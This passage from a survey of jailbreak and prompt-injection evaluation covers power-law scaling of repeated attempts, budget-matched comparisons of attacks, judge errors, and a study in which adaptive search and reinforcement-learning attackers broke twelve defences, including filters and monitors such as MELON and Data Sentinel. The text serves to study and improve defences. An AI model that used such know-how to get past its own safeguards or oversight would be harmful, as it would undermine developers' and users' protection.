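A rough argument explains the exponent. After k attempts, most prompts with p well above 1/k have broken, and most with p well below 1/k have not. The unbroken share is therefore close to the share of prompts with p < 1/k. Integrating C pᵇ⁻¹ from 0 to 1/k gives (C/b) k⁻ᵇ, which has the same power of k as the theorem but a slightly different constant. For the even spread, b = 1 and C = 1, so the theorem gives 1/k, close to the exact 1/(k + 1).

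For scrambled text, the fitted exponents ranged from 0.26 on Gemini 1.5 Pro to 0.49 on GPT-4o mini. Exponents below 1 mean that prompts are concentrated near p = 0 and that the attacker progresses slowly. At b = 0.3, halving −log ASR takes about ten times as many attempts.

Llama 3 8B was the only model whose average failure rate fell faster than a power law. Schaeffer and colleagues explain that every prompt broke within the budget, so there were no nearly impossible prompts to slow the decline. If every prompt has at least some probability q above zero of breaking on each attempt, the average failure rate after k attempts can't exceed (1 − q)ᵏ, which falls exponentially. Hughes and colleagues report a final success rate of 94%, not 100%, because their reviewers rejected some of the successes GPT-4o had flagged. The program had already stopped on those prompts, so nobody knows whether they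 would have broken later. The exception therefore depends partly on trusting GPT-4o's judgements.

In an appendix, Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge another limitation of the Best-of-N data. The program stopped at the first success, so most prompts contributed only one success from which to estimate p. A prompt that broke on the fifth attempt might have p = 0.2 or p = 0.02. The researchers consider this a minor correction, and the theorem doesn't depend on it.

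They also offer two reasons why power laws keep turning up. People design benchmarks to contain a range of difficulty, and researchers are more likely to publish a striking pattern than a messy one. If the first reason is right, the exponent partly reflects the choice of prompts, so a developer couldn't treat it as a fixed property of the model.

### SABER's forecasts from 100 attempts

Testing every prompt thousands of times is expensive, so it would be useful to predict the result from fewer attempts. Hughes and colleagues fitted their power law to the first 1,000 attempts and predicted the success rate at 10,000, with an average error of 4.4 percentage points for text. The predictions were consistently too low for models with high final success rates.

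Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, start from the individual prompts instead. Their method, SABER, makes n attempts on every prompt and counts the successes. It then fits a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, α and β. Near zero its density is proportional to pᵅ⁻¹, so α plays the part of b in the theorem. The version of SABER that worked best then uses

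ASR(N) ≈ 1 − (1 − ASR(n)) (n/N)ᵅ

Suppose 60% of prompts have broken after 100 attempts and the fitted α is 0.3. Ten times as many attempts multiply the unbroken share by 10^(−0.3), or about a half, so the forecast for 1,000 attempts is 80%. A smaller α means slower growth. (One remark in the paper has this the wrong way round, but the formula is clear.)

Feng and colleagues tested this on the same 159 HarmBench prompts with three attacks, two target models and two automatic judges. SABER used 100 attempts to predict the success rate at 1,000, with a mean error of 1.66 percentage points. A simpler method, which estimates each prompt's p separately and puts it into the single-prompt formula, had a mean error of 12.04 points.

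The simple method does badly because it treats a prompt with no successes as unbreakable. If each attempt on a prompt has a 0.003 probability of success, there is a 74% chance that 100 attempts will all fail, but only a 5% chance that 1,000 will. SABER uses the whole set of prompts to estimate how many of those with no successes could be broken with more attempts.

The same reasoning gives an estimate for a single prompt that has failed repeatedly. With α = 0.4 and β = 4, values that Feng and colleagues used in a simulation, the chance of at least one success in another 1,000 attempts after 50 failures is about 70%. After the same 50 failures, the chance was nearly 100% for set A and 0.06% for set B. The record on other prompts therefore helps to predict this one, but only if this prompt is typical of the set, which a request that the developer has taken special care to block probably isn't.

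The study also found that the ranking of attacks can change with the budget. Against GPT-4.1-mini, ADV-LLM, a model trained to write attacking suffixes, beat random scrambling on the first attempt. Scrambling had overtaken it by 15 attempts, and at 1,000 the scores were 93% for scrambling and 75% for ADV-LLM, according to one of the judges. The invented sets show how this can happen. If the breakable tenth of set B had p = 0.2, an attack on it would score 2% on the first attempt, twice the score for set A, but set A would be ahead from the tenth attempt on. As the budget grows, an attack with a slight chance on every prompt overtakes one that does very well on only a few. This is one reason it is unfair to compare attacks at different budgets.

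### Biroli's challenge to the power law

SABER's formula keeps the exponent fixed as the budget grows, but Biroli (2026) argues in *Escaping Alignment* that the exponent changes. The argument borrows from the physics of glass, in which particles escape from traps of varying depth. In Biroli's model, each prompt has a baseline level of safety, and each random alteration of the prompt meets a barrier of random height. Averaging over the alterations gives each prompt an effective barrier, E = −log p, where p is the prompt's odds. These barriers are approximately normally distributed across prompts, with mean μ and standard deviation σ, so p is approximately log-normal.

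The difference from a beta distribution lies in the hardest prompts. As p approaches zero, the density of a log-normal distribution falls off faster than any power of p, so extremely hard prompts are scarcer than a power law requires. No fixed exponent results. For large N, the exponent is approximately

b(N) ≈ (log N − μ)/σ²

and it keeps rising with the logarithm of the budget. If σ is large, it rises slowly, and a short stretch of the curve can easily pass for a power law.

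Biroli tested this on five open models with between 3 and 9 billion parameters, using up to 400 harmful prompts. The main experiment made 100 alterations of each prompt and drew 300 responses to each alteration. A separate run made 10,000 alterations with one response each, to test whether a statistical model fitted to results from up to 100 alterations could predict the results at 10,000.

On the two instruction-trained Qwen models in this test, Biroli's predictions of the unbroken share were typically off by a factor of about 1.2, while those from SABER's beta distribution were off by factors of about 1.7 and 1.9. On the smaller Qwen model, the two methods were equally accurate only up to about 300 attempts. Biroli's model also did better on prompts it hadn't been fitted to.

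The measured exponent rose from 0.1 at two attempts to more than 2 somewhere between 100 and 1,000 attempts. Part of that rise is consistent with SABER, because under a beta distribution the exponent also starts low and approaches α only as the number of attempts grows. But the measured exponent never levelled off, which is evidence against a fixed exponent.

At very large budgets, the average failure rate depends mostly on the hardest prompt in the finite list of breakable ones. Once that prompt is nearly the only one left, the average is its own exponential curve divided by the number of prompts. Other researchers had reported a switch from a power law to exponential behaviour, and Biroli attributes it to this effect. Biroli drew random subsets of the prompts and found that the switch came later in larger subsets, as it should if the length of the list causes it. A benchmark of a few hundred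 prompts therefore can't show how a model would behave on the hardest request in a million.

Some earlier results are consistent with a rising exponent. Hughes and colleagues' forecasts were too low where success rates were high, and 9 of SABER's 12 forecasts at 1,000 attempts were also too low, mostly by a point or two. A short list of prompts could produce the same bias, so this is only weak evidence.

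SABER's experiments include a commercial model and three quite different attacks, but they stop at 1,000 attempts. Biroli's make ten times as many attempts, but only on small open models. Most of Biroli's experiments also add random noise to the numbers that represent the prompt inside the model. An outside attacker can't do that, though Biroli found the same structure with scrambled letters.

Biroli's main judge was poor too. In a human audit on one of the models, only 14% of the responses it flagged were really harmful, compared with 79% for HarmBench's stricter judge. Biroli therefore repeated the tests on the Qwen models with stricter labels, and the log-normal model still beat the beta distribution. Under those labels, up to 43 of the 400 prompts never produced a harmful response. The log-normal model and the beta distribution both assume that such prompts have tiny, positive odds of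 success, but ten thousand failures are consistent with any odds from zero to about 0.03%.

The dispute makes little practical difference when extrapolating tenfold, where SABER has the broader evidence. Only Biroli directly tests a hundredfold extrapolation. If the exponent keeps rising, a forecast that holds it fixed will understate the risk from persistent attackers.

### From a test set to a deployment

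A developer preparing to release a model has a related problem, because the model may receive billions of queries and a test covers perhaps a few thousand. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, tried to predict failures that are too rare to appear in the test.

Best-of-N puts many attempts into each prompt, and in the long run its average depends on the hardest prompts, those with p near zero. In a deployment, many different queries arrive and each may get only one response. The developer wants to know whether any of them will succeed, which often depends on the few queries with the highest p. The chance of at least one harmful response to n queries is

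1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

This can be large even if every p is tiny. With 100,000 queries that each have p = 0.00001, it is 63%.

Jones and colleagues measure p for each test query, even when the query fails, by sampling many responses or, with less computation, by calculating the probability the model assigns to one particular harmful answer. They define Q(n) as the value of p that only one query in n reaches. In a test of 1,000 queries, the tenth-highest p estimates Q(100) and the highest estimates Q(1,000). To estimate Q(100,000), they transform p into a score, ψ = −log(−log p). A result from extreme value theory, the statistics of rare maxima, suggests that log n is roughly a straight-line function of ψ for the highest scores. They fit the line to the ten highest scores and extend it.

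For the main test, a language model wrote 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, asking in different ways how to make it. Jones and colleagues fitted their line to a small sample of queries and compared the forecast with the highest p in a much larger sample. When they forecast from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the sample sizes and models they tried, the figure was 72%. The average error was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have missed by a very wide margin.

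They compared the straight-line fit, which uses only the highest scores, with a second method that fits a curve to all the scores. The second method underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the straight line. They call the second method log-normal, but it assumes that −log p is log-normal, whereas Biroli assumes that p itself is. Its poor results therefore aren't evidence against Biroli, whose dispute with SABER is in any case about the other end of the distribution.

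Most of these tests used the probability of one fixed sentence, but a model can word the same dangerous information in many ways. In a smaller experiment, the researchers sampled at least 100 responses to each of 10,000 queries and looked for a key word in the responses. Their predictions of whether the highest p would exceed 0.5 were correct in 75% of cases.

The method can also help red-teamers decide how to spend their budget. Jones and colleagues forecast whether a cheap attacker model writing many queries would find a higher p than an expensive one writing fewer. They chose correctly 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always picking the more common answer. When the options differed by a factor of more than 100, they were right 79% of the time.

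The researchers tested forecasts for deployments up to about 1,000 times larger than the test sample. Going from a few thousand test queries to billions is an increase of around a million times, and they had no way to check a forecast at that scale. They also drew the test and deployment queries from the same source. Attackers who change their questions after seeing what the model refuses would draw from a different source, and the study did not include any.

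## Comparing one try with 392 tries, and how to match budgets

Success rates rise with repeated attempts, so one attack can outscore another just because it gets more tries. Chouldechova and colleagues found an example in a 2023 paper by Yangsibo Huang and colleagues, which introduced a jailbreak called Generation Exploitation. On Llama 2 13B, an open chat model from Meta, Huang's team reported a success rate of 0.89 for their method and 0.31 for GCG, the gradient search, and concluded that theirs was more effective.

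### 392 responses against one

Generation Exploitation leaves the harmful request unchanged and varies the settings that control how the model picks its words, such as temperature, which sets how random the choice is. Huang's team tried 49 combinations of settings and drew eight responses with each, or 392 per prompt. A scoring program picked the most harmful-looking response, and a judge decided whether it was a success. GCG ran for 500 steps on each prompt, but the researchers drew only one response using the final suffix. Comparing Generation Exploitation's 0.89 success rate with GCG's 0.31 therefore essentially compares the best of 392 responses with a single response.

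If a prompt has a 1% chance of breaking on each try, the formula for repeated attempts gives

1 − 0.99³⁹² ≈ 0.98

The unequal counting doesn't make GCG the better attack. Its one response came after a long search that required a lot of computation, and Generation Exploitation probably used far less. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest a closer comparison: test 392 of the 500 suffixes that GCG produces during its search, and count a prompt as broken if any of them works. This would match the number of responses but not the computation.

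### What plain repetition achieves

To separate the effect of the settings from the effect of repetition, Chouldechova and colleagues repeated the experiment with the same 100 base prompts and drew 49 responses to each prompt under every setting. On Llama 2 13B, the one-shot rate stayed near 0.2 except at the highest temperatures, while the best-of-49 rate climbed as the settings made responses more random.

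The two rates diverge because randomness changes how the chance of success is distributed across prompts. At higher temperatures, many prompts became less likely to succeed, but more of those that had almost no chance of succeeding gained a small one. As with the invented sets of prompts in the previous section, the best-of-49 rate can rise while the one-shot average stays the same. Settings mattered more on the smaller Llama 2 7B, where the one-shot rate also rose with temperature.

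A second experiment tested whether elaborate jailbreaks beat repeating the unmodified prompt. An earlier study by Chu and colleagues had given 17 jailbreaks about 50 attempts per prompt, but its baseline was a single response to each unmodified prompt. On Llama 2 7B, the baseline scored 0.31, the best jailbreak scored 0.88, and most of the others scored below 0.6. When Chouldechova and colleagues sent the same 160 unmodified prompts 50 times each at a high temperature, the score was 0.83.

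They warn that the 0.83 and the 0.88 aren't directly comparable because the judges were different, though they expect the judges to agree on most responses. That may be optimistic, since their paper mentions two judges that disagreed about that same top-scoring jailbreak. A rule-based judge gave it 24% on Claude Haiku and 40% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while a ChatGPT judge gave it 64% and 36%, reversing the order of the two models.

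A later experiment suggests that the 0.83 may be too high. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) sent 50 unmodified harmful requests to Llama 2 7B 100 times each. The classifier that Chouldechova and colleagues used as their judge gave a success rate of 80%. A language model with stricter scoring instructions gave 50%, and a rough manual check gave about 42%. The requests and temperature differed from those behind the 0.83, so these results can't be used to correct it. But when the model answered each request only once, every judge gave a success rate of zero, so repetition alone seems to make a good share of the requests succeed.

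Some of Chu and colleagues' prompts are also not clearly harmful, such as requests for tips on using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues checked the ten prompts about political activities against OpenAI's rules and found one clear violation, seven borderline cases and two that were plainly acceptable. Such prompts raise the scores of both plain repetition and elaborate jailbreaks, which makes the gap between them look smaller.

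### Two conditions, and the judge's errors

Chouldechova and colleagues give two conditions that together make a comparison of success rates meaningful. The first, conceptual coherence, requires the two rates to estimate quantities that are worth comparing. For example, it makes no sense to compare three-year survival on an old treatment with two-year survival on a new one, however many patients took part. Comparing 392 tries with one fails this condition for the same reason, even if the judge makes no errors. The second, measurement validity, requires each rate to measure its quantity accurately. Testers can check these conditions only after specifying what counts as success, which goals they assume attackers have, and what resources attackers may use.

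The paper illustrates a failure of measurement validity with two systems on which attacks truly succeed half the time. The judge is right about 80% of the responses from each, yet on average it reports a success rate of 0.46 for one and 0.60 for the other. These figures imply that the judge catches 76% of the real successes on the first system and wrongly flags 16% of the failures, while on the second it catches 90% and wrongly flags 30%. Two judges made a similar error with a real model, Claude 2.1, often mistaking one of its safe behaviours for a harmful response. They rarely made this mistake with other models.

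The choice of judge can matter more than the choice of attack. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) compared judges with human labels on 596 responses and found that three general-purpose language models caught between 6% and 65% of the real successes. Biroli rescored the same 12 million responses from one model under different judging rules and got success rates per attempt of 4.4%, 0.3% and 0.12%.

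A judge's false positives add up over repeated tries. Nguyen and colleagues calculate that a judge that wrongly marks 1% of failed tries as successes would credit an attack with breaking 39.5% of prompts after 50 failed tries at each. After 392 tries the figure would be 98%, so a perfect defence would look as weak as one that really fails on 1% of tries. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) treats collecting false positives through repeated sampling as a form of judge-hacking.

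That calculation assumes the errors are independent and equally likely on every prompt, but real errors tend to cluster. Biroli found that almost all the apparent jailbreaks on the 20 prompts one model resisted best were false alarms, and these made up about 1.4% of the responses. At that rate, a prompt that never truly breaks has a 76% chance of at least one false success in 100 tries. Giving two attacks the same number of tries doesn't solve this if one of them produces more responses that the judge wrongly marks as successes.

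### The same number of calls for everyone

The most direct way to match budgets is to give every attack the same number of attempts. In *Fair ASR*, He, Wen and colleagues (2026) allowed each of 11 attacks up to 100 calls to the target model per request. Every response counted as a call, including refusals and any generated during an attack's warm-up. They chose this unit because every attack has to call its target, testers can count the calls exactly, and a company can limit them or ban an account that makes too many. They counted calls to the attacker's own language model separately.

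The table gives average success rates across five target models on JailbreakBench for five of the attacks. TAP is related to PAIR and explores a tree of rewrites. Rainbow Teaming builds an archive of varied strategies, and ReNeLLM has a language model reword the request and place it inside an innocent-looking task.

| Calls allowed per request | ReNeLLM | TAP | Best-of-N | PAIR | Rainbow Teaming |
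|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40.4% | 16.4% | 9.2% | 0.8% | 2.2% |
| 5 | 83.8% | 36.4% | 27.2% | 29.8% | 24.4% |
| 10 | 92.4% | 45.2% | 38.4% | 36.8% | 33.4% |
| 30 | 97.8% | 59.6% | 59.6% | 43.0% | 55.0% |
| 100 | 99.4% | 71.6% | 78.6% | 54.4% | 77.2% |

ReNeLLM leads at every budget, but the order below it changes. Best-of-N, which only scrambles the spelling, draws level with TAP at 30 calls and has passed it by 100 calls. Of the eight automated attacks ranked, PAIR is last at one call, third at five and sixth at 100. A ranking made at a single shared budget is therefore fair only for that budget, which is why He and colleagues recommend publishing the whole curve. They also warn against reading much into small gaps, because the confidence intervals of some attacks overlap.

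Simple methods did well under equal limits. CodeAttack, a set of eight hand-written templates that disguise a request as a programming task, averaged a 91.2% success rate with at most eight calls per request. Even with 100 calls, no automated attack except ReNeLLM did better.

ReNeLLM's lead looks less impressive when calls to the attacker's own model are counted. On Llama 3.1 8B, it needed one call to the target to reach a 60% success rate, but an average of 17.5 calls to the attacker model. PAIR needed 13 calls to the target and 7.1 to the attacker model. ReNeLLM is therefore the better choice for an attacker who fears detection, but one short of computing power would do better with PAIR.

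The rankings also depend on the targets. He et al. gave some of the attacks 20 calls per request on GPT-5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6, with GPT-4o as the judge instead of Llama Guard 4. ReNeLLM and TAP had average success rates of 35.3% and 35.0%, and Best-of-N averaged 7.0%. CodeAttack succeeded on 33% of requests on GPT-5 and 11% on each of the other two models. A new attack, which they built from the most efficient parts of the older ones, averaged 70.3%.

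### Discounting for effort

Menon and Cheng (2026), in *Beyond Attack Success Rate*, keep each attack's usual limit and take points off for using it. A failure scores zero and a success scores

1 − c(K/N)²

where K is the number of calls to the target after the first, N is the maximum, and c sets the size of the penalty. The researchers chose c = 0.2, so a success always scores between 0.8 and 1. They recommend publishing the average score beside the ordinary success rate, never in place of it.

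The comparison covered GCG, PAIR and a one-step attack called PAP, which rewrites the request only once, so its score is not discounted. The discount moved PAIR below PAP on two of the three models. On Vicuna, PAIR fell from 17% to 13.6%, against 16.2% for PAP. On Mistral, it fell from 31% to 24.8%, against 25.0%. The reversal on Mistral depends on the choice of c, because with c = 0.19 PAIR would have scored 25.1% and stayed ahead.

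The penalty is also a poor measure of effort. PAIR's discounted scores are exactly 0.8 times its ordinary ones, so every success received the full penalty. PAIR used all 20 of its rounds on each prompt, which means the discount doesn't show which prompts were easier. Since the formula uses the share of an attack's own limit, PAIR loses as much for 20 rounds as GCG would for 250 steps. GCG ran all 250 steps, but Menon and Cheng counted only those up to the step that produced its best suffix, an allowance PAIR didn't get. Setting the same N for every attack and counting every step would remove both problems, though someone would still have to choose c.

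### Cost per success

Dividing the average budget used per prompt by the success rate avoids an arbitrary penalty. *TRACE* (Miah, Anika and colleagues, 2026) uses this measure to test a defence of the same name, which makes a model reason about the whole conversation before it replies. The average includes the budget used on prompts where the attack never succeeded, so the result is the total budget used divided by the number of successes.

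When all prompts are equally hard, this measure has the advantage of not depending on the limit on attempts per prompt. If every prompt has a 1% chance of breaking on each attempt, and the attacker stops at the first success, the attacker needs an expected 100 attempts per success whatever the limit. But suppose a tenth of the prompts have a 10% chance and the rest can't be broken. The figure is still 100 attempts per success with a limit of one, but it rises to about 148 with a limit of ten and 910 with a limit of 100, because more and more of the attempts go to prompts that can't be broken. Attempts per success therefore needs a stated limit just as much as a success rate does.

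Miah and colleagues counted turns for some attacks and whole attempts or rounds of revision for others, so we can't tell from their figures which attack takes the least effort. To compare defences, they divided the effort an attack took on the defended model by the effort it took on the undefended one, which cancels the units. TRACE multiplied the effort required by 3.1 to 122, depending on the attack.

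The multiplier of 122 comes from an attack called ICON, which succeeded on two of 120 harmful goals (1.7%). It would have been about 81 with three successes, about 244 with one, and infinite with none. The measure is least stable for the strongest defences, where the results look most impressive. Using cost instead of success rate also didn't change the main ranking, since TRACE beat every other defence on the same six of seven attacks by either measure.

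### Reporting rules

Nguyen and colleagues ask researchers to define success, say whether a percentage counts responses or goals, and record the number of responses, separate searches and calls to other models. They also ask researchers to give unmodified prompts as many tries as the attack gets, check the judge against human labels, and plot success against budget, but they don't propose a new score.

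Their experiments show why each detail matters. They tested eight attacks on three small models. Translating requests into less common languages ranked first, with a success rate of 96.0%, when any response without a refusal phrase counted as a success, but last, with 2.7%, under the stricter scoring instructions. Of the 50 responses they reviewed from one model, 31 had simply translated the request back into English.

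The researchers also reversed the ranking of two attacks on Vicuna by changing their budgets. A method that repeatedly rewords the request scored 64% with up to 25 responses per goal, while a fictional-story template called DeepInception scored 32% with one. With at most five responses each, DeepInception scored 66% and rewording 16%. The change also cut rewording from five separate searches to one, so the researchers don't attribute the whole reversal to the number of responses. Reporting only "five attempts" would not show whether an attack had five separate searches or five responses within one search.

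Following the rules takes a lot of work, and this study doesn't fully follow them. By its own account, it didn't validate its main judge or repeat the complete experiment, and the same model helped to run two of the attacks it later judged. Still, reporting rules have an advantage over a single score, because readers with the full record can calculate whichever rate they need. Chouldechova and colleagues often couldn't do this with published jailbreak studies, which left definitions ambiguous or omitted the calculation from the released code. For example, some papers use "Top-1" for the share of prompts that at least one variant of an attack breaks, and others use it for the success rate of the single best variant.

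### What a count of calls leaves out

Calls can differ greatly in how much computation they use, so *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) counts arithmetic operations, including those of the attacker model and the judge. It compares PAIR with an attack that picks at random from eight ready-made disguises. On one version of Tulu 3, an open model, PAIR had the higher success rate after ten steps, 75% against 67%, but needed about twice as much computation to succeed on half the prompts. GCG needed about 13 times as much as the disguises, because it tests 128 candidate suffixes at every step.

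He and colleagues object that outsiders can't measure the computation inside a closed model, and that two attacks using equal computation may carry very different risks of detection. Their own unit leaves out the length of messages and the price of access. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) instead estimates an attacker's spending in dollars.

Neither calls nor computation includes the time people spend developing an attack. In the formula C(n) = F + cn, both mainly measure the effort per prompt, c, and miss the human part of the one-time effort, F. This favours hand-written attacks. *Fair ASR* counts every query made by a program that learns by querying the target, but not any time or failed drafts that went into CodeAttack's ready-made templates. The eight disguises in *Risk Under Pressure* have the same advantage. He and colleagues list the effort of developing templates by hand among the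 things their method omits, and Nguyen and colleagues' detailed list of resources to record doesn't include hours of human work.

The omission would matter even more when comparing programs with people. Scale AI's red-teamers needed only a few messages per jailbreak, so counting calls would make them look very efficient and leave out the time they spent on each one.

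## Twelve defences attacked by search programs and by 500 people

Human time is easier to account for when people spend it once per defence and a program does the rest. Researchers who attack image classifiers, programs that sort pictures into categories, have long worked this way. Their attacks produce adversarial examples, which are pictures altered so slightly that a person would hardly notice, but enough to make the classifier choose the wrong category. The researcher studies a defence and writes an attack for it, and a computer then runs the attack on every picture in the test set. In the formula C(n) = F + cn, almost all the human effort goes into the fixed term F.

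Nasr and colleagues, most of whom work at OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, applied this approach to twelve language model defences. They released the study in October 2025 and published it at the USENIX Security conference in 2026. They also ran a contest with over 500 participants, because programs have been much less reliable at attacking text than images.

### How researchers broke image defences

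Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, examined thirteen defences from leading machine-learning conferences. Nearly all the developers had already tried adaptive attacks on their own work, but Tramèr and colleagues got past every defence. They read each paper and its code, guessed where the defence might fail, and wrote a loss function (a score for the attack program to raise) to exploit the weakness. If the attack failed, they used what they had learned to write a better one.

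One of the thirteen, k-Winners Take All, sets all but the largest values in each layer to zero. A tiny change to the picture then makes the output jump, so an attacker can no longer tell from the gradients how to change the picture. This can hide adversarial examples from a gradient search without removing them, and a person who notices this can switch to another kind of search. No single strategy would have worked on all thirteen defences, and Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated".

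In the same year, Croce and Hein automated much of this work in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (2020). Their program, AutoAttack, runs four attacks with the same settings on every defence and counts the defence as failing on an image if any of the four succeeds. For 48 of the 49 models in their main test, accuracy under attack was lower than the developers had reported. The difference was more than 10 percentage points for 13 models and more than 30 points for eight.

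For k-Winners Take All, accuracy under attack fell from a reported 52.4% to 18.5%. One of the gradient-based attacks was ineffective against it, while the only attack that uses no gradients lowered accuracy to 20.4% by itself. Croce and Hein recommend AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences. A defence that survives it may still fail against an attack designed specifically for that defence.

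Language models might eventually write such attacks. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) gave AI agents the paper and code for each of many image defences and asked them to produce a working attack. One agent broke 75% of 24 textbook versions but only 13% of 51 real implementations. Another, with a stronger model, broke 54% of the textbook versions and 21% of the real ones. The first agent ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, so these figures are weak evidence of what current models could do.

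Nasr and colleagues argue that developers of language-model defences forgot the lessons of this earlier research. Most tested their defences on a fixed list of old attacks, or ran a general-purpose program such as GCG without adjusting it to the defence. Running GCG this way is automated but not adaptive. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) had already called an adaptive attack a necessary part of any proposal for a defence.

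### One loop and four kinds of attacker

The attacks in the twelve-defence study all follow the same loop. The attacker proposes one or more candidate inputs, scores how close each came to success, selects the promising ones, and uses them to update how it produces the next batch. A static test uses a fixed list of attacks and has no update step, so a defence that blocks the whole list once will keep blocking it.

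A gradient attacker uses the model's internals to propose changes and score them. Nasr and colleagues consider such attacks unreliable on text, where a small change in wording can have large, unpredictable effects. They used GCG, a gradient attack, on only one of the twelve defences.

Their reinforcement-learning attacker is a language model without safety training. In each session it sends an input, receives the response and a score, and tries again, for five rounds. It runs 32 sessions for each test case, and the researchers use the results to update its weights. They also give it the method section of the paper describing the defence, which automates some of the reading that Tramèr and colleagues did themselves.

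The search attacker keeps a pool of candidate attacks and prompts Gemini 2.5 Pro to improve on a sample of them, generating eight new versions at a time. A second model reads the results and scores each attack from 1 to 10. The researchers wanted a graded score because a plain yes or no would not distinguish a near miss from a complete failure, and the search would become little better than guessing.

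Human attackers go through the same loop mentally. Contestants typed an attack into a web page, watched the AI system's reasoning and actions, and then revised the attack.

For each defence, the researchers chose the attacks they expected to work best. They tested eight of the twelve on AgentDojo, a prompt-injection benchmark in which an AI agent uses tools such as email and a calendar. The search program attacked 80 combinations of a user's task and an attacker's goal, making up to 800 attempts at each.

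### Results by type of defence

The results below for attacks by search programs are for Gemini 2.5 Pro, except those for MetaSecAlign, which is itself a model, and MELON, which was tested with Llama 3.3 70B.

| Type | Defence | What it does | Success of the adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Spotlighting | Marks the trusted text and tells the model to concentrate on it | 99% (search) |
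| Prompting | Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | 95% (search) |
| Prompting | RPO | Adds a protective prompt tuned against known jailbreaks | 98% (reinforcement learning), 96% (gradient) |
| Training | Circuit Breakers | Trains the model against jailbreaks | 100% (reinforcement learning) |
| Training | StruQ | Trains the model to ignore instructions in data | 100% (reinforcement learning) |
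| Training | MetaSecAlign | Does the same for agents that use tools | 96% (search) |
| Filter | Protect AI | Detects and blocks injections | 90% (search) |
| Filter | PromptGuard | Detects and blocks injections | 94% (search) |
| Filter | Model Armor | Detects and blocks injections | 90% (search) |
| Filter | PIGuard | Detects and blocks injections | 71% (search) |
| Secret | Data Sentinel | Checks whether the input stops a model from repeating a hidden key | Bypassed in every case (reinforcement learning) |
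| Secret | MELON | Runs the agent a second time with a different request and compares its actions | 95% (search) |

Most of the developers had reported attack success rates near zero. MetaSecAlign's developers, for example, had reported 2% on AgentDojo's static attacks. The reinforcement-learning attacker broke Circuit Breakers on every HarmBench prompt it tried. Scale AI's red-teamers broke RR, a defence that uses the Circuit Breakers technique, on about half of their prompts, but the two tests differed in too many ways to compare directly.

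Nasr and colleagues also ran one of AgentDojo's standard attack templates, and their results suggest that static tests can mislead in more than one way. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, the template succeeded 30% of the time with no defence, 28% with Spotlighting and 26% with PromptGuard, so a static test was enough to show that those two defences added very little. On GPT-5 Mini, the template never succeeded, with or without a defence. A developer who used the template to test a new defence only on that model would have measured a 0% success rate and could have credited the defence, even though the search program broke 75% of the cases on undefended GPT-5 Mini.

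The study's headline result, over 90% success against most defences, depends partly on the choice of model. The search program attacked seven add-on defences on each of four models, making 28 pairings. Its success rate was at least 90% on 14 pairings and at least 80% on 19, and averaged 83%. All nine results below 80% involved either GPT-5 Mini or PIGuard. Success against PIGuard ranged from 49% to 71% depending on the model, and the lowest rate on GPT-5 Mini was 47%, against Spotlighting.

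That 47% seems inconsistent with the researchers' view that prompting defences add no protection. It is 28 points below the rate for undefended GPT-5 Mini, and with 80 cases, chance is unlikely to explain the gap. But Spotlighting made almost no difference on the other three models, so it may just work better with GPT-5 Mini. Nasr and colleagues believe, but didn't test, that a larger budget with several parallel searches per case would also break GPT-5 Mini most of the time. More attempts within a single search probably wouldn't be enough, since most searches stopped making progress after 100 to 200 attempts.

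PIGuard did better, but it also cut the share of users' ordinary tasks that the agent on Gemini 2.5 Pro completed, from 74% with no defence to 39%. A filter that blocks so much legitimate work will stop some attacks as well, and few companies would accept it. Protect AI's filter also cut task completion to 39% but stopped far fewer attacks.

Successful searches were usually short, with the median number of attempts before the first success ranging from 13 to 110 across the pairings. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, the median was 13 with no defence, 14 with Spotlighting and 46 with PIGuard. On GPT-5 Mini, it was 58 with no defence and 110 with MELON. These medians exclude the cases the program never broke, so they understate the effort most where the defence worked best.

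### Feedback, inside knowledge and what the twelve leave out

The search program beat MELON more often when it was given details of the defence's design. MELON runs the agent a second time, with the user's request replaced by an instruction to summarise what the tools returned. If the agent takes the same action in both runs, the user's request can't be the cause, so MELON flags a suspected injection. Without information about this design, the search program succeeded 76% of the time on Llama 3.3 70B. When the researchers gave it full details of the paper and code, it soon found attacks that behaved differently in the two runs, and its success rate rose to 95%.

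Feedback is a separate advantage for an attacker. *CoER* (2026) tested a trained attacker model that could make up to three injections per task against a small open model. The attacker succeeded on 38.75% of 1,187 tasks when it could see the results of its earlier attempts, and on 29.57% when it could not. It therefore succeeded about three-quarters as often without feedback, though three injections leave little room for learning.

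Learning over many rounds mattered much more against Data Sentinel. This defence prompts a detector model to repeat a secret key and ignore the untrusted input, then flags the input if the key is missing from the reply. An attack has to redirect the main model while the detector still repeats the key. The reinforcement-learning attacker failed almost completely at first, and a tester who stopped then would have concluded that the defence was sound. The attacker later found by chance a few inputs that partly worked, and quickly improved on them.

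Longer training also gives the attacker more chances to exploit the scoring. Against StruQ, where the goal was to make the model print a particular phrase, the attacker earned a high score by repeating a string many times, which revealed nothing useful about the defence. The researchers needed their manual checks partly to weed out such results.

Nasr and colleagues left "plan-then-execute" systems such as CaMeL out of the twelve. In these systems, the agent decides what to do before it reads any untrusted material. An injection can't change a plan that already exists, so the attack would be certain to fail in most of the chosen cases. The researchers fairly object that such systems suit only some tasks, but leaving them out means the study doesn't show every known defence failing.

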